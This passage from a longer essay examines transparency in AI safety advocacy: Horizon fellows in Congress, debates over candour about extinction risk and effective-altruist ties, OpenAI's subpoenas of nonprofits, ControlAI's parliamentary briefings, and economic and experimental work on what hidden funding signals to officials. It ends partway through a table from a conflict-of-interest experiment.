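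Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon turns down money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to bring about specific policy outcomes, and a 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs says that it takes no corporate or government funding. Refusing corporate and government money sets it apart from the AAAS programme. The rule about policy outcomes would not have excluded Open Philanthropy, which wanted more people in government who shared its priorities but didn't ask for any particular law.

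Neither rule covers fellows who come from AI companies. Zwetsloot responds that former employees are sometimes the companies' sharpest critics. Some are, but an office can't tell in advance which fellows will be.

In 2023, critics feared that fellows would help OpenAI and Anthropic. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected instead that they were promoting effective altruists' goals, above all limits on selling advanced chips to China. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which at least suggests that Horizon isn't working for one party. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that the host decides what a fellow does. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls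 and effective altruism. In 2026, opponents of safety groups made fellowships part of a much broader attack.

### Did fellows change any laws?

There is good evidence that fellows work on legislation, but very little that any law would have been different without them. The best candidate for such influence is the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer their most advanced products to American customers before foreign ones. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in August 2025, after hosting a Horizon fellow, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. While the fellow was there, the office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

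This is suggestive, but Banks could easily have wanted the bill anyway. Many Republicans who worry about China support export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. An office that already cares about chips is also more likely to ask for a fellow who understands them, so the office's interest may predate the fellow.

Horizon is a little more direct in its own publicity, where it credits one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls". That shows what she worked on, but not whether the committee would have acted differently without her.

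The offices that answered Politico in 2023 mostly played down their fellows' role. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement" in AI. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which has several provisions on AI research. The committee had since hired the fellow full time, the aide said. Senators have an obvious reason to say they make their own decisions, and critics have an incentive to emphasise the fellows' influence. More than half a dozen researchers sceptical of the movement's warnings told Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that funded staff were skewing the debate, but they were judging from outside the offices.

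A proper test would compare the bills, amendments and hearing questions of offices that got a fellow with those of similar offices that applied but didn't get one, before and after the placements. It would work best where chance decided which office got the fellow, for example when a fellow had offers from two offices and could take only one. Horizon and the offices hold the necessary records, but nobody seems to have run such a test.

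The fellowships may influence careers more than particular bills. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, every fellow who had finished the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service, though it was too early to judge how much the fellowship had changed their careers. Some would have ended up there anyway. But a fellow whom a committee hires permanently may still be advising it ten years later, paid with public money instead of by Horizon, and so with no outside funder to disclose.

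## Whether advocates should be open about beliefs and affiliations

When Politico investigated the fellowships in October 2023, AI safety advocates were already arguing with each other about secrecy. Some thought AI development should stop but were asking governments for much less. Others avoided mentioning which advocates they knew. The dispute was partly moral, but much of it was about the factual question of whether advocates who talk openly about human extinction lose access to officials.

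### Reasons for saying less

An advocate might have twenty minutes in a Senate office to argue that AI companies should have to report serious incidents. She believes that advanced AI could kill everyone. To explain why, she would have to persuade the staffer that AI systems far more capable than people are possible, that companies may build them soon, that nobody knows how to control them, and that losing control would be fatal. The staffer could get stuck on any of these claims, and they might never discuss the reporting rule. She could instead talk about criminals using AI to break into hospital computers, a risk she also believes is real. The staffer would understand it at once, and it supports the same rule.

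Olivia J, who had moved to Washington to work on AI policy, admitted to this kind of temptation in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Olivia J had also heard secondhand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after that person brought up existential risk. Other staffers had warned that the subject would be poorly received.

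Mentioning effective altruism can also hurt an advocate's case. It may remind the listener of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major effective altruist donor who misused customers' money at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, which collapsed in 2022. Even an advocate who never met him could then have to spend the meeting discussing him. Olivia J would have been happy for journalists to write that ties to the movement were a reason for some suspicion, as long as they added that its members had thought hard about catastrophic risk. In Olivia J's experience, they usually mentioned only the suspicion.

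Publicity can also cause harm unrelated to the speaker's reputation. If one political party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone. A government told that AI will soon be immensely powerful may decide to build it first. Olivia J leaned towards accepting requests to keep quiet when the worry was speeding up a race, but disliked them when the worry was bad press.

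These reasons justify different amounts of silence. Lack of time is a good reason to leave extinction out of a short meeting, but not to leave it off the organisation's website. Stigma is a reason not to open with an affiliation, but a much weaker reason to hide it from someone who asks. Only the fear of a race is a reason to say nothing to anyone, and that reason became harder to rely on once the companies themselves were advertising how powerful their systems would be.

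### Donor privacy and the OpenAI subpoenas

Donors also have reason to want secrecy because someone might punish them for giving. American courts have taken this risk seriously since the 1950s, when Alabama tried to drive the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the civil rights organisation, out of the state. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over its membership list, and it refused. Members whose names had come out earlier had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the order violated the members' freedom of association.

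Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) extended this protection to donors who had much less to fear. California required charities to give its attorney general the confidential tax schedule that names their major donors, to help investigate fraud. The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. Under its "exacting scrutiny" test, a government must show that disclosure is substantially related to an important interest, and must tailor its demand narrowly to that interest. California collected names from tens of thousands of charities but hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online.

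The two rulings still allow many disclosure laws. The Court upheld the registration of lobbyists in United States v. Harriss (1954) and rules requiring disclosure of who pays for election advertisements in Citizens United (2010). The rulings also limit only what the state can compel. A think tank may legally refuse to tell a senator who funds it, but the Court has never said that refusing is good conduct.

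A private company involved in a lawsuit can also demand donors' names. In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk in court, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, an AI policy group. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in August, one addressed to the organisation and one to him personally.

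OpenAI sent another subpoena to The Midas Project, a small watchdog group. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding the group, but also asked for all its other funding sources, with dates and amounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* adds that OpenAI demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

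OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, complained that the groups would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funded them. If a rival had been paying them secretly, officials who listened to them would have wanted to know.

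But this only justifies asking about rivals. A complete list of donors, with amounts, would show a powerful company who had paid for criticism of it, and a nonprofit with a handful of staff could easily spend weeks answering the request. OpenAI's concern for transparency also looks selective, because it later funded the California children's coalition whose messages didn't mention OpenAI.

The case for donor privacy seems strongest for people who give modest sums and have something to lose, such as an OpenAI engineer who sends $500 to The Midas Project. It is much weaker for a billionaire's foundation that supplies most of an organisation's budget. The foundation can withstand a hostile company, and it is the funder an official most needs to know about.

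### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) argued against discretion about beliefs. They were running Conjecture, an AI safety company, and had met many people who wanted to halt progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. These people thought a halt was politically impossible, so they publicly backed something milder and avoided saying anything strictly false.

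When advocates mention only a milder proposal than the one they privately favor, listeners will probably conclude that they think it is enough. Leahy and Alfour hold that advocates who can predict this mistake and let it happen are lying, whatever their intention. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. They wrote that many safety advocates had loudly endorsed these policies while privately believing that a saner world would stop building AGI right away.

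They also argued that each person's silence makes it harder for everyone else to be honest. Advocates who avoid an idea because it sounds extreme help to keep it sounding extreme. When they called for a halt, people told them that most of the field disagreed. ARC, a research organisation that promoted the scaling policies, described its own version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which made a moratorium look like the extreme.

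Suppose ten researchers want a pause, but nine of them will say so only if at least three colleagues already have. The tenth speaks out alone and looks like a crank. If two of the nine find the courage to join in anyway, three have spoken and the other seven follow. Without anyone having changed their mind, officials would then hear this view from ten people instead of one.

The example depends on the silent nine really wanting a pause. Leahy and Alfour's evidence for this came from private conversations, which nobody else can check. As a remedy, they asked anyone who held the view to write it down in public, which would at least test the claim.

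In the most popular reply, a commenter named Daniel objected to the word "lying". He was right on the traditional definition, but an advocate who relies on the listener's mistake still misleads by omission.

Daniel's better objection was that someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a chance of passing, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20. Advocates now face this choice in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under which a new federal regulator would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. An advocate who wants a complete ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can sincerely support all three as improvements, but she has to say yes if a senator asks whether she would go further.

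Leahy and Alfour's point about the collective effect still holds despite this reply. Ten advocates who want a ban could each back a licensing bill and be ready to answer honestly about their views, and a senator who never asked would still believe that no expert wants a ban. The senator would be wrong about something important even though none of the advocates had been dishonest. This seems a good reason for at least the heads of organisations to state their full view publicly, even if they focus on the bill in meetings. Leahy and Alfour likewise cared most about leaders and funders, because everyone below them tends to copy what they do.

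### Keeping quiet and asking others to keep quiet

Habryka and Olivia J recorded their dialogue in response to Leahy and Alfour, and agreed with much of what they said. Both sympathized with people who don't explain extinction risk to everyone they meet. Habryka tried his best to explain his work to contractors and others, but some still thought he ran a web start-up.

Olivia J was more critical of tone. A typical policy briefing says that AI has great potential and great risks, and that society must balance innovation with safety. That isn't false, but it doesn't sound like it comes from someone who thinks we might all die, and officials who hear it may never consider the drastic measures such a person would want.

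Habryka objected mainly to people hiding whom they knew. He had often heard of advocates in Washington who recruited fellow effective altruists into important policy posts, asked them to play down their personal connections, and punished anyone who talked about them openly. Olivia J had experienced a milder version. A few people in AI governance outside Washington had said they would downplay their friendship with Olivia J if asked how they knew each other, and they wanted Olivia J to do the same, so being honest would have seemed disloyal.

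An advocate who keeps quiet about their own affiliations is making a choice about themselves, but asking friends to keep quiet too makes those friends help with the concealment. It also makes the affiliations much harder to discover, because an official who asks around will get the same evasive answer from everyone.

Olivia J settled on answering honestly if asked about ties to effective altruism and never asking others to downplay them, while feeling free to keep a distance from the movement and not bring it up. Some people in the field use a similar standard called the onion test, which lets an advocate leave things out as long as a listener who later learned everything wouldn't be surprised.

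Habryka wanted a stricter rule. He accepted secrecy for dissidents under a dictatorship, or for gay people in a hostile society, because the people asking would do something seriously unreasonable with the answer. He didn't think it was enough for advocates to have considered the public's suspicions and decided they were mistaken. Olivia J had reviewed the common complaints about effective altruism and found several fair, including the complaint about conflicts of interest with AI companies. That makes it harder to argue that the public can't handle the information.

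FTX had changed Habryka's mind about how much secrecy the movement could claim. After such a large fraud, he said, "you really lost your conspiracy license", since people had failed to pay attention to these relationships once and now had good reason to want to know about them. By "conspiracy", a word he was uneasy about, he meant a group hiding its alliance from people who would object. Bankman-Fried had also been a very effective lobbyist. From conversations with people he considered well informed, Habryka believed that FTX had been less than a year from using a bill, the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, to win something close to a monopoly on US derivatives trading, though others may judge the bill differently. More troublingly, he said he couldn't distinguish Bankman-Fried's methods from those that other effective altruists were still using, which would be even harder for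 an official outside the movement.

One of Habryka's examples is less convincing. A senator who had mentioned apocalyptic risks from AI asked Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, how likely they were and how soon they might come. By Habryka's account, Matheny said "I don't know". Habryka took this as evasion, but the answer could equally have been true.

Olivia J and Habryka both distrusted Conjecture, where Olivia J had worked for about half a year. Olivia J said that its staff often left out information knowing that this would mislead people. Habryka said that Alfour had pressed LessWrong to delete comments criticising OpenAI, on the grounds that they would damage relations with the AI companies. Olivia J had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture. If Habryka's version is right, Leahy and Alfour were inconsistent, though their argument could still be correct. It would also suggest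 that even some of the strongest supporters of candour found it hard to be candid when they had relationships to protect.

### Does candour cost access?

ControlAI, a campaign group where Alfour now works, has come closest to testing this. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and it started briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the MPs and staffers who were shown the group's draft statement all said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

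The number had reached 125 by May, with 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gave the number of lawmakers briefed in all countries as 279 in March. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* now gives a figure of more than 400 across the US, the UK, Canada and Germany, and also lists over 30 Canadian supporters.

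The early advice was clearly wrong, at least for Britain in these years. The signatures also roughly followed the pattern expected from the example of the ten researchers. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which they began introducing their colleagues and each new signature took less work.

Of the parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting and weren't already supporters, about 48.5% signed. That figure is impressive, but it excludes everyone who declined to meet. Suppose a group writes to 1,000 lawmakers about extinction, 150 agree to meet, and 75 sign, for a success rate of 50%. If a letter about hospital hacking would have brought 300 meetings, being candid about extinction has halved the group's access, but the success rate doesn't reflect that loss. ControlAI could test for this effect fairly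 easily by randomly varying the wording of its invitations and counting the replies.

The analysis that reports the 48.5% also comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. The writers disclose this connection. They chose eight well-known British campaigns for comparison and found ControlAI among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. But signing a statement on AI is very different from joining a caucus or defying one's party over Europe, so the ranking doesn't mean much.

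The text that parliamentarians signed is also milder than ControlAI's own position. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but does not mention a ban. García Martínez writes that conversations turned more directly to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Even the most candid campaign in the field therefore began by asking for less than it wanted. This seems honest, because ControlAI says on its front page that it wants a ban.

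By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the Prime Minister to support a bill prohibiting superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI drafted the bill. The government declined to support it, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

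ControlAI has had far less contact with ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found about one documented ministerial meeting on AI for ControlAI, against at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies. At the department responsible for AI, ControlAI had none, while all non-industry groups together had 28. These figures don't show that anyone turned ControlAI away, because it mostly approached ordinary members of Parliament, and it also briefed the Prime Minister's office. Ministers may still prefer to meet groups with milder messages.

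There is less evidence from the United States. ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. Mass_Driver, an advocate quoted by García Martínez, met staff from at least five offices in December 2024 who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. People in these offices seem to have been uninformed about AI risk rather than hostile to hearing about it, which is a better situation for a candid advocate than Olivia J's colleagues feared.

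Frank talk has become more normal in Washington. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence and might automate their own research any year now (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). A week earlier, Barrett (2026) had reported on a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely, and former insiders like him are easier to take seriously than 25-year-olds from think tanks.

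It is unclear whether candour would have worked earlier. Habryka suspected that the cautious advice had wasted at least a year. In his account, people began ignoring it after FTX collapsed, and the open letters that followed in 2023 were what moved policy. He also thought advocates had missed an opportunity when Bill Gates and Elon Musk showed interest in AI risk around 2015. But he allowed that everything might have depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Olivia J doubted that anyone could have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians two years after ChatGPT came out, so the success of those briefings doesn't show whether candour would have worked before it.

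Experiments on the public have had mixed results. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against Raji's fear that concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about immediate harms, at least in people's opinions.

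Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a randomised trial in 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and were then asked how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. A group trying to fill a town hall would do well to talk about data centres and water. But the trial didn't measure whether warning of extinction makes a speaker less credible, and a legislator deciding whether to take a meeting is in a very different position from a citizen deciding whether to sign a petition.

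Advocates who are open about their beliefs and affiliations probably lose some meetings, but far fewer than the cautious advice suggested, and fewer in 2026 than in 2023. How many they lose also depends heavily on whom they need to reach.

### Many legislators or a few advisers

Charbel-Raphael best explains why experienced people still disagree. A blunt pitch is fine in a parliament with hundreds of members, where a bad first meeting loses only one of them, but much riskier in a government where three or four people decide AI policy and all know each other. Suppose a blunt pitch wins over half of those who hear it and permanently puts off the other half. That yields 75 allies among 150 MPs, but in a group of four advisers, the two who were put off may well change the other two's minds.

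This is why CeSIA works mainly with the executive in Paris and hasn't copied ControlAI. Charbel-Raphael also thinks that campaigners who hold out for a moratorium neglect cheap measures that could pass, such as compulsory incident reporting. But Charbel-Raphael warns that patient advocates risk becoming sycophants if they never say what they really believe.

Advocates can let other people be blunt. AI Safety Connect, a group that organises events alongside international AI summits, invites officials to hear researchers such as Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks disaster is almost certain. Some officials have left shaken. This is acceptable as long as the organisers will say, if asked, how far they agree with the speaker.

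Alfour objects that CeSIA measures its success by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Officials mostly cite what was already acceptable to them, so an organisation could collect citations for years without changing anyone's mind. Charbel-Raphael takes this objection seriously, and also concedes that outside pressure may have made much of insiders' access possible. An election can also end that access by removing every official the insiders know.

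CeSIA faced this choice when about ten civil society groups drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of the groups had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the draft named no specific risk because its writers feared that officials who disagreed with one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, pushed for the risks to be included, and finally sent its own submission naming them. The other groups' guess about how officials would react was defensible, but an official who read only the joint letter would not have learned that many of its signatories were worried about a catastrophe.

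## What an observer can infer from secrecy

A safety group that conceals its main funder may be protecting the donor from harassment, or it may know that the donor's name would ruin its case. An official who discovers the concealment has to decide which explanation is more likely. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that outsiders find it hard to tell principled attempts to gain influence from selfish ones, so they look at who would gain power.

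### Judging advocates by the power they gain

Ngo calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence inside governments and companies, prefers to hire and fund people who already worry about AI risk, recruits students, and tries to prevent the release of some research and models. He doesn't accuse its members of selfishness, and he accepts that getting anything done requires gaining some power. But a selfish group would do many of the same things, so outsiders have little reason to trust what a group says about its motives.

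He thinks AI safety groups seek power more than most other advocacy groups. Many of their members judge actions by results, which makes power an obvious thing to want. They also tend to believe the rest of the world will act too late. The movement is young and draws on a narrow elite whose members want much the same things.

Ngo's second claim is that society defends itself against anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever their motive. Suppose a safety group proposes a board of experts to license advanced AI models. Its opponents will notice that people from safety groups would probably sit on the board and decide which models companies may build. They can object to that without settling whether the risk is real. Ngo considers this defensive reaction useful, because people often invent arguments to justify gaining power. He warns that damage to a group's reputation builds up over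 time, though he thinks advocates can easily overestimate the importance of bad publicity and devote too much to avoiding it.

Finally, he expects these strategies to become more of a gamble. As advanced AI becomes more important, people who took it seriously early could gain a great deal of power, but it will also attract rivals who are extremely good at winning power struggles.

Ngo advises advocates to put more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public or designing safeguards against concentrated power, because such work looks much less like a bid for control. He also wants them to care more about whether decision-makers are competent enough to handle a confusing crisis and less about whether they already worry about AI, since most officials will start to worry as AI improves. A fellowship that followed this advice would select more for general ability, as TechCongress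 did, than for agreement with its funder.

He later added that advocates should stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone with that mindset will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan. When the attempt backfires, they become more worried and try even harder to control people.

Some of the first replies to Ngo's post were about his employer, OpenAI, which the post did not originally mention. Readers accepted that he wasn't hiding the job, which was on his profile, but pointed out that newcomers wouldn't know about it and that OpenAI might benefit if safety groups had less influence. Ngo added a disclaimer. He explained that he had concentrated on safety groups partly because everyone already expects companies to seek power.

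Other readers doubted that seeking power is what provokes people. They cited the Gates Foundation, which works with dozens of governments and sometimes lobbies them, ordinary think tanks, which exist to influence policy, and Goldman Sachs, which recruits more elite students than all the effective altruist groups together. They attributed the backlash to breaking norms, as FTX did, and to failing to convince people that you won't push them aside. Ngo answered that the Gates Foundation does attract distrust and conspiracy theories, even though it mostly avoids wider political issues. But he agreed that the triggers needed specifying, and suggested a broad political agenda, unlimited scope to expand, and dealings with other powerful people that outsiders can't see.

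This seems to me too important to leave as an afterthought, since it turns secrecy into a cause of distrust in its own right.

If two foundations have the same budget and aims, the one that discloses its meetings with ministers deserves less suspicion.

A defender of Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, objected to treating the movement as a single bloc, since Open Philanthropy's main donors would not let it fund Lightcone. Ngo compared this objection to an Episcopalian telling a non-Christian neighbour that she has nothing to do with the Baptists. The groups do differ, but an outsider who sees that they share friends and policies will still hold one group's secrecy against the others.

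A later commenter on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argued that the advice hardly matters. In the commenter's view, American voters have sorted themselves so thoroughly by party that any prominent issue will polarise them unless the electoral system changes. Even advocates who look legitimate would then have to choose between getting attention for AI and keeping support from both parties. That prediction looks too strong so far, since AI was prominent in the 2026 elections and Public First Action still found candidates to support in both parties. Even if it proves right, officials will still need to decide whom to trust.

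### How much a hidden funder should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an observer can learn from a hidden funder. Suppose that 20% of advocacy groups are self-serving and that 80% of those hide their funder. Suppose also that 30% of well-meaning groups hide theirs, perhaps because their donors fear harassment. Then

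P(self-serving | hidden) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%.

Suppose that 20 of 100 groups are self-serving and the other 80 are well-meaning. If 16 of the self-serving groups and 24 of the well-meaning ones hide their funder, then 40 groups are secretive. When an official learns that a group is one of these 40, her estimate of the chance that it is self-serving should rise from 20% to 40%, but it is still more likely to be well-meaning.

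The answer depends heavily on what honest groups normally do. The table keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Well-meaning groups that hide their funder | Chance that a group hiding its funder is self-serving | Chance that a group naming its funder is self-serving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 30% | 40% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, honest and self-serving groups hide their funders equally often, so the official learns nothing about a group's honesty from whether it discloses them. Self-serving groups hide their funders just as often in the top row, but secrecy there is strong evidence that a group is self-serving because honest groups hide theirs much less often.

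These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But disclosure law gives some idea of which row applies. American social welfare groups don't generally have to name their donors, so an unnamed donor there is fairly weak evidence of bad motives. In Brussels, where nonprofits on the lobbying register have to name their main funders, leaving one out is much more suspicious.

Intimidation can also make secrecy harder to interpret. If OpenAI's subpoenas frighten honest groups into hiding their donors, hiding becomes less suspicious, and a group with a bad reason for secrecy is harder to identify. An honest group that publishes its donors makes the remaining secrecy easier to interpret.

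There is a little evidence on how many donors have a strong reason to hide. USC Gould School of Law describes a comparison of American states that strengthened campaign finance disclosure between the 2004 and 2008 elections with states that didn't. Donors in the states that strengthened disclosure stopped giving at a rate only about 2 percentage points higher than expected. Most of them evidently didn't mind disclosure much, though an average across ordinary campaign donors may obscure a few people with a great deal to lose.

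*Disclosure in Democracy* (Denes, Scanlon and Schulz, 2022) finds that political contributions from undisclosed sources tend to arrive just before an election, often pass to other groups, and are more likely to support candidates in close races and in places where voters have less information. This looks more like avoiding voters' attention than avoiding harassment, which donors would presumably fear all year. But all kinds of campaign spending peak before elections, and close races attract disclosed money too.

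Two reasonable observers can also draw very different conclusions from the same secret. If 30% of honest groups hide their funders, an observer who starts out thinking that half of all groups are self-serving will put the probability at 73% for a group that hides its funders, while one who starts at 5% will put it at only 12%. A critic of effective altruism and a friend of the movement could therefore both reason correctly about the same story of a hidden grant and disagree more afterwards than before.

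The easiest way to learn more is to ask the group who funds it. Suppose that 90% of the self-serving groups that hide their funder refuse to tell an official in private, while only 30% of the well-meaning ones refuse. A refusal then raises the chance that the group is self-serving from 40% to 67%, and a truthful answer lowers it to 9%. Leaving a funder off a website is much weaker evidence than refusing to answer a direct question, because many more honest groups have an innocent reason for the omission.

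### Why silence should become bad news

The table does not show why honest groups would disclose anything voluntarily. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom proposed an explanation now known as unravelling.

Suppose five groups lobby on AI and get 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their money from AI companies. Each wants officials to think its share is low. It can prove its true share at no cost or say nothing, but it can't fake the figure. If all five say nothing, an official who knows the five shares but not which group has which will assume 50% for each.

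The groups at 0% and 25% do better by proving their figures. The official then knows that the other three average 75%, so the group at 50% discloses as well. The remaining two average 87.5%, so the group at 75% also discloses. Only the group at 100% is still silent, and the official can infer its figure.

Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model costs less to own over its lifetime. A careful customer would wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

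In practice, disclosure rarely goes this far. Firms withhold relevant information, defendants stay silent, and some politicians don't release their tax returns, even though people are suspicious of all of them (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The argument depends on several conditions that AI advocacy often fails to meet.

One condition is that disclosure doesn't harm the group that discloses. Suppose that naming its funders hurts each of the five groups as much as appearing to get an extra 30 percentage points of its money from industry, because donors leave or a company sends subpoenas. The groups at 0% and 25% still disclose. The group at 50% doesn't, because disclosure would leave it as badly off as if officials thought its share was 80%, while silence leads them to assume 75%. The groups at 75% and 100% also stay silent, so officials overestimate the industry share of the group at 50% and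 underestimate that of the group at 100%.

The official also has to know that the group has the information. A small charity that joins a coalition may not know who funds the coalition, so a member that does know can pass for one that doesn't. And she has to be able to trust what the group discloses. A foundation's tax return can confirm a grant, but no outsider can check a group's statement that it has no other donors.

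Unravelling can also stop because the group doesn't know what its audience prefers, as CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses. A group with money from Anthropic might visit one senator who considers Anthropic the most responsible AI company and another who thinks Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. Disclosing the money would help with the first senator and hurt with the second, so a group that doesn't know their views may prefer to say nothing to either. Its silence then doesn't mean that it considers the money shameful.

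Even if all these conditions hold, unravelling works only if people treat silence as bad news.

### Do people notice what they haven't been told?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information could disclose it or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average.

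Legislators get very little of this feedback, and voters get even less. A legislator may hear from a group for years without learning who paid for it, unless a journalist finds out. The groups with the most to hide can therefore do better by saying nothing than Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies.

Experiments with political advertisements have found similar results. For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from the 2010 Senate race in Missouri. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), the advertisement came from the super PAC American Crossroads and attacked the Democrat Robin Carnahan, and the experiment had 1,213 participants. Some participants then saw a plain list of the group's top five donors and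 how much each had given, while others read a news article about the group.

The donor list made the advertisement less effective, but a news article naming the top donors did not. A news article about the group keeping its donors secret reduced the advertisement's effectiveness the most. So people punished secrecy, at least when a journalist had explained it to them.

Viewers reacted much less when the advertisement itself admitted the secrecy. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,020 people online and showed them an advertisement attacking a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson. One version ended with the statement that the sponsor "does not disclose the identity of its donors". Another named four large donors, including one who had given $3 million.

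Every version of the attack lowered Erickson's favourability, by more than one point on a five-point scale. The notice about undisclosed donors hardly helped him. More people said they would vote for him after seeing the named donors than after seeing that notice, but the donor list wasn't significantly better than no disclaimer. The researchers thought the notice might be too subtle for the average voter.

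Other results are mixed. Wood found that voters use information about campaign finance transparency when they choose between candidates. Lesenyie found that the standard federal disclaimer usually made no difference to how people responded to an advertisement. Primo studied ballot measures and found that disclosure reports added little to what voters could learn elsewhere. People seem to care about hidden funding when someone draws their attention to it, but they seldom notice it by themselves. A group that hides its funder will therefore probably face no consequences for a long time, but may face serious ones if a reporter takes an interest.

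### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. An official may therefore be at risk even when an adviser has admitted a conflict and she tries to allow for it.

Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in full. Some of the 147 students estimated the value of jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely before writing down a suggested value for an estimator. The experimenters paid all estimators and some advisers for accuracy, but paid other advisers more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, they disclosed this incentive to the estimator in a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

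| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
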